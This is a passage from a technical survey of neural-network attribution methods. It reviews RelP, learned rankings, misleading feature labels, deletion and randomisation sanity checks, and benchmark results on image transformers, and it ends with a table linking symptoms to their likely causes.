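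Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Anna". They used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in who was the giver. The table shows how well the estimates from attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) correlated with activation patching. The last column is for the running sum that every block adds its output to.

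| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP was better in all but one of these comparisons, and the improvement for MLP outputs in GPT-2 was very large. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the GPT-2 results may not hold for larger models.

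The researchers also applied RelP to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a task that required choosing between singular and plural verbs. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP found sets of features about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and used less computation. Removing the error terms from the running sum severely damaged performance.

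The evaluation skipped the first third of each circuit because early components tend to respond to particular words. Those components link the features to the raw input, so the experiment is weak evidence that tracing works all the way back to the words.

### Newer ways of ranking components

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, pass the output direction of the chosen token backward through the model. One backward pass scores the input tokens, attention heads and neurons together. On Llama-3.1-8B, their scores for 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. On a reading comprehension task, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

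However, its contributions don't add up closely to the score. At the input, the average gap between their total and the score was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The method can therefore rank components usefully without dividing the score correctly. But on the task of identifying who receives the object, simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did better overall, 92.9 to 86.9.

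*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking instead of calculating it with a fixed rule. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components at their original values. It shifts the others towards their values for a different prompt, then adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The components can be sparse autoencoder features, and the error term then gets its own score.

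The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how far the selected components favour the right answer over a wrong one. A partial model can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so the higher score doesn't mean that the method was almost three times as faithful. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that rewards small sets of components that keep the answer right. On that measure, the standard version of their method scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

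The rankings from weaker gradient methods differed from the learned one mainly on MLPs, and much less on attention heads. This fits the RelP results, in which plain gradients often did worst on MLP outputs. AttnLRP was among the methods that agreed well with the learned ranking. But a learned ranking applies to a whole task, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer to one input.

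### Wrong labels

A feature helps a reader only if its label is right. According to *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for cross-layer transcoders, people typically interpret features by collecting the texts that activate them most, and often have a language model write the descriptions. These texts can mislead, as Ameisen and colleagues found with a feature they thought stood for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. When they checked it on all additions of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

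Choosing examples by contribution helps, as the watermark channels showed, but it still depends on how someone interprets a few pictures. Changing the feature and observing the output is a better check. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. A label based only on what activates the feature omits those connections.

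### Features that don't match the model

A learned dictionary can also divide the computation in ways the model doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A larger transcoder reduces the error but splits concepts into more specific features. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, so a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

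A transcoder can give the right outputs through different steps from the model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over many layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, which made its graph easier to read but may have hidden part of what the model did.

Interventions on the original model partly confirm the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed a feature in both the model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for a long chain from a word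 to an answer.

Using the network's own channels avoids reconstruction errors, but a single channel can detect several different things. For example, the same channel detected watermarks, whiskers and webs.

### The amount to read

One heatmap becomes hundreds of maps if every channel gets its own, and an attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Removing unimportant nodes helps but also discards part of the explanation. For one acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained these graphs:

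| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

They also grouped related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. CODEC's modes group channels automatically, and Achtibat and colleagues draw an atlas that shows only the channel that contributes most in each region of the picture. In their user study, the explanations people found least clear led to the most correct answers, so the extra reading can be worthwhile. But the participants only had to answer one yes-or-no question, and interpreting 55 connected nodes without a specific question is much harder.

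## Testing whether an attribution is right

A clear heatmap can still be wrong, and nobody has the correct attribution for a trained classifier to compare it with. People can only test predictions that should hold if the attribution is right. An attribution can pass one test and fail another, so it makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, because the later results are meaningless if the attribution fails it.

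### Adding up the contributions

If a method is meant to satisfy completeness, the sum of the contributions divided by the score, or by f(x) − f(x′) for a method with a baseline, should be 1. Computing this ratio at every layer on the way down shows where a problem starts. Suppose the ratio is 0.97 near the top of a network, 0.95 a few layers lower and 0 at the next reading. The slow decline probably comes from biases and stabilisers, which absorb a little at each step. The drop to 0 almost certainly comes from a mistake between the last two readings. If the cause of a small loss is unclear, one can set the biases and other added constants to zero in a test copy of the network. A conserving rule should then give a ratio of 1, apart from rounding and the effect of the stabiliser.

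In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) show that inspecting the heatmap can't replace checking the relevance totals. They extended AttnLRP to five image transformers that reduce the resolution in stages, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The totals either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still located the objects well, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point.

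One cause was a normalisation layer that kept its ordinary gradient. The widely used model library timm defines special versions of these layers, so a program that replaces only the standard version misses them without raising an error. Nishankar and colleagues added a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

A low ratio doesn't always mean there is a programming error. In the same paper, holding the attention weights fixed retained 0.82 of the total, while AttnLRP's rule for the softmax retained 0.29. The softmax rule loses this much by design, as the section on transformers explained, and it located objects better on one model. But its contributions leave out most of the score, which matters to anyone reading them as shares of it.

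As the absolute-value rule showed earlier, a perfect total doesn't mean that a rule divides the score correctly.

### Planting a known answer

One can test the division itself with a task in which only certain inputs carry information about the label. The experiment with L shapes did this for template matching. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a stricter design in which each picture contains two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. They trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The same picture then has two different correct heatmaps, so a method that only outlines every object will fail. The methods they tested highlighted the object that determined the label, and these maps looked different from those of a model with random weights.

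A test with a planted rule works only if the model has learned the rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran such a test on simulated cells with known gene links, but the model predicted the response of all genes with an error of 0.855, compared with 0.606 for predicting the average response. The attributions may therefore have missed links because the model had not learned them, rather than because the attribution method failed.

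One study used a comparison worth copying to test whether its attributions recovered links better than chance. It scrambled the true network 999 times, keeping the number of links into and out of each gene the same. With all the available links as the answer key, the contributions traced to genes did better than the scrambled networks (p = 0.001).

They then imitated a more realistic situation, in which a biologist knows only which of the six most affected genes are direct targets. The attributions easily beat random targets, which would have looked like a discovery if that had been the only comparison, but they no longer did significantly better than the scrambled networks. They had favoured the genes that responded most to each disturbance, without distinguishing its direct targets from the rest.

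Many studies compare heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of objects instead of a planted answer. This test is weaker because a correct heatmap can highlight the background, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*.

A planted task shows only that a method can find a clear, isolated cue in a model trained for the test, but the model to be explained may combine hundreds of faint cues.

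### Deleting inputs in order

Deletion tests the attribution on the real model. One ranks the regions of an image by their contributions, replaces them one after another starting with the highest, and records the score each time. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with the sum over k = 0, …, L

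Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. The result is averaged over many images.

For example, suppose an image has four regions that supply 5, 3, 2 and 0 points of a score of 10, and one deletes three of them:

| Order of deletion | Scores | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 10, 5, 2, 0 | 5.75 |
| Random, on average | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5 | 3.75 |
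| Least important first | 10, 10, 8, 5 | 1.75 |

The random order is necessary because deleting any region tends to lower the score, so 5.75 means little on its own. Deleting the least important regions first tests the other end of the ranking, and the score should then stay high for as long as possible. Many recent studies report the gap between the two curves, which is 4 points here. Others start from an empty image and insert the most important regions first.

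The deletion test checks only the order of the regions. An attribution of (7, 2, 1, 0) also adds up to 10 and ranks the regions in the same order, so it passes both the arithmetic check and the deletion test, although its first share is 2 points too high. Checking the sizes of the shares requires comparing the contributions of sets of regions with the effects of deleting those sets.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, with random colours, and repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the colours chosen. Two LRP rules had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's filters backwards. On one collection, the plain gradient did worse than a random order. The researchers explained this by saying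 that these photographs differed from the network's training images, which made its gradients for them unreliable.

For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and counts how often the prediction flips. The paper also notes that if the test measured the change in probability instead, a method that scores each token by zeroing it should in theory do best, because it measures the same effect directly. A high deletion score is therefore weaker evidence when the attribution method also works by deletion.

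#### Unnatural inputs

The main objection to the test is that a photograph full of grey or random squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because evidence was removed or because the picture is strange. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement colour or pattern. The test's results therefore depend on the choice of baseline, as do those of the methods it evaluates.

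Samek and colleagues chose random colours deliberately. They regard a region as relevant if destroying its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they argue that a more realistic filling would introduce the assumptions of the model that produced it. The random-order control partly supports their choice, since removing regions in either order produces strange pictures. The support is only partial because removing scattered patches may make a picture stranger than removing a single compact area.

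A simpler response is to check whether the result holds across several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a type of image model without attention, fixes its settings on one set of images and tests them on 1,000 others, first with the average colour and then with a blur. Testing each replacement separately is better than averaging, because an average can hide that a method outperforms others with one replacement and does worse than them with another. Still, no replacement is neutral, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats such scores as valid only for the chosen way of altering the image.

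The most thorough response is to retrain the model on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In a test called ROAR, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, train a new model from scratch and measure how much accuracy drops. According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a method that passes down only positive gradients) both did worse in this test than a random ranking.

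But because ROAR retrains the model, it measures how much information the remaining pixels hold, which is weak evidence of what the original model used. Suppose the horse classifier from the section on Fisher vectors depended entirely on the source tag. A new model trained on images without the tag could learn to recognise horses and lose little accuracy, so the test result would suggest that the tag hardly mattered. ROAR also requires a full round of training for each method and each percentage of pixels.

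Deletion tests are also limited because they check only the classifier's output, however natural the replacements are. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that an altered image's score may come through different internal pathways from the original score.

### Scrambling the weights

An attribution is supposed to describe a particular trained model, so it should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, proposes two tests of this. One replaces the learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new heatmap with the old. The other retrains the model on the same images with shuffled labels, so it can't learn anything meaningful about the categories.

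The paper's motivating example for the tests is an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines. It contains no trained model, yet its output looks much like many published heatmaps. This is a reason to doubt judgments of a heatmap based on how well it traces the object.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave similar maps whether the model was trained on real or random labels. Some of this similarity is expected, because methods that multiply by the input assign zero to black pixels. For a white digit on a black background, they can highlight only the digit, whatever the model's weights are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the outline of a bird stayed visible in gradient-times-input maps for the same reason.

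#### Rules that hardly depend on later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious failure when they tested most of the methods that replace the gradient with a custom backward rule, including deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP. Sixt and colleagues randomised the later layers of two large image networks and a small one, and most of the methods still produced nearly the same heatmap, although those layers determine which class the network predicts.

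They also kept the weights unchanged and asked each method to explain a random class instead of the correct one. They compared the two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

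The cause is a property of matrices. A redistribution rule turns the contributions in one layer into those of the layer below by multiplying them by a table of shares. Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative. Take a network with two units in every layer, and suppose that the first unit always passes 0.7 of its contribution to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit passes down 0.4 and 0.6:

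| Layers passed | All credit starts at unit 1 | All credit starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The two starting points could stand for two classes with completely different evidence at the top of the network, yet four layers down their attributions are almost equal. Each layer mixes the credit, which shrinks the difference between the columns to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of its previous size. With non-negative shares that add up to 1, this factor can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the two units pass their credit to entirely separate places.

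Signed shares can avoid this. If the first unit passed down 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the factor would be 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and the difference would grow slightly. In the same way, signed rules can amplify small differences that don't matter, which makes their maps noisier.

Sixt and colleagues prove the general result for long products of non-negative matrices, except in cases such as units that share no inputs. The product approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the heatmaps for display removes the differences in scale, so they look identical. In simulations, the product converged exponentially fast.

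Allowing negative shares doesn't always prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule still converged in the tests with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on one of the large networks, but the maps were noisy. The basic LRP rule didn't converge, because it is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks.

DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them mix at each layer, so a negative contribution that goes through a negative weight becomes positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is strong evidence for their explanation, in which the mixing is what prevents convergence.

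They suggest people missed the problem because the standard test images contain a single object. A map that highlights the cat is a plausible explanation for "cat", and nobody checks the map for "spaniel". The failure may not matter much where local texture is all the evidence there is, as in some brain scans, but it matters a great deal for telling a dog from a wolf. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps differently, as showing the input information that the model used and not a score for each input. Readers still can't learn from them why one class beat another.

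#### Flaws of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation and deletion tests rank methods very differently. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did badly when the researchers randomised the weights. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies.

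Part of the reason is that people measure change with SSIM. Two unrelated noise patterns have an SSIM close to zero, which counts as the best possible result, so a method that produced a random heatmap every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

The randomised network is also more like the original than it seems. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, randomising the layers above them can't make the grass affect the output. Skip connections carry a signal past the randomised weights, and in ResNet-34 the class scores before and after randomising one late layer were clearly correlated. When the scores are correlated, an accurate attribution should stay similar.

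Strong units tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of units that feed another unit through random weights. If the groups are the same size and every unit in one is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one.

Test results also depend on the set-up. Integrated gradients failed the original test with absolute values but passed when other researchers kept the signs. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks.

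Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether an attribution responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that do. That seems right. Their objections apply much less to the random-class result, because Sixt and colleagues obtained it on the intact trained model. The good deletion scores don't refute that result either, because in a picture of one object, blurring the object's most striking parts will lower the score for its class even if the attribution would rank those parts first for any other class.

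Explaining a second class is the better test to run first, because it needs no retraining or scrambled weights and detects the fault that matters most. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) includes a score based on this test among its nine measures. A score near 1 means that the map ignores the class.

### Benchmarks on current models

Most of the evidence above comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,000 photographs to test 13 methods on eight image classifiers, seven of them transformers or hybrids. The table shows two of the paper's measures for four of the classifiers. The first number is the share of images in which the highest-ranked pixel fell inside a box around the object. The second is the share of the total attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline.

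| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.93, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.39 | 0.92, 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad (mean of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.97, 0.46 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.92, 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.38 |
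| Random | 0.61, 0.18 | 0.61, 0.18 | 0.61, 0.18 | 0.61, 0.18 |

One test checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box around the object. A perfect score is very weak evidence that the attribution is right, because a random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on Swin-B even though only half of its attribution was on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, it did worse than a random pixel.

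Rankings of the methods carried over poorly between classifiers. The average rank correlation was 0.35, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. How well a method works on older networks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a new one. The classifiers also differed in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture alone may not explain the differences.

The benchmark's faithfulness measure, which correlates contributions with the effect of altering random sets of inputs, barely separated the methods. Nishankar and colleagues take this as a warning about relying on one measure. But they used only 20 sets per image, each containing 224 inputs, less than half a percent of the image, and they acknowledge that the finding is specific to this configuration. They also took the absolute value of every contribution before scoring, which disadvantages methods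 whose contributions have meaningful signs.

In the ViT-B/16 comparison from *Playing the Network Backward*, described earlier, AttnLRP did best on the deletion test, but other methods did best on other tests. KernelSHAP's highest point fell on the object most often (0.961), partly because its maps are constant over large patches, so only one pixel of the top patch had to touch the object. The alpha-beta rule's maps changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image, with a sensitivity of 0.166 compared with 1.290 for the gradient.

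The randomisation results make that stability less attractive, because the alpha-beta maps also kept the most structure when the researchers replaced all of the transformer's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value. Similarly, attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, but it located objects barely better than chance. A map that never changes is perfectly stable, so stability counts in a method's favour only once the map has passed the other tests.

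*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for its deletion and insertion curves because the choice of replacement affects the results. It also looks for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. Based on these studies, a practical way to choose a method is to run a small comparison on the model in question, using tests that match the intended use.

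### Symptoms and likely causes

When an attribution fails a test, the way it fails often points to the cause. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the known failures to a few choices, such as the baseline, the path, the method of altering inputs and the conservation rule. The table applies this idea to problems a user can see.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same map for every class | A positive-only rule in too many layers; attention weights used as an attribution; evidence that the classes really share | Explain a random class; use signed rules near the output; explain the difference between two logits |
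| Totals that drift from layer to layer | Ordinary gradients through normalisation or attention; full credit to both paths of a skip connection; biases or stabilisers that absorb credit | Print the ratio at every layer; look for layers without a rule; report the absorbed part separately |
| Credit on blank regions | Plain gradients, which respond to what could be added; template rules that count matching zeros; an absent feature spread evenly over the image; a blank area that is real evidence | Replace the region with another plausible background and measure the score |
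| Blocky maps | A coarse final layer enlarged to the size of the image; a transformer's patch grid; equal shares within each patch | Shift the picture a few pixels and see whether the blocks move with it; trace through the lower layers |
| Maps that change with the baseline | Multiplication by x − x′, which gives nothing to pixels that equal the baseline; inputs that interact; baselines that ask different questions | Choose the comparison first; average the attributions over many suitable baselines; state the choice |
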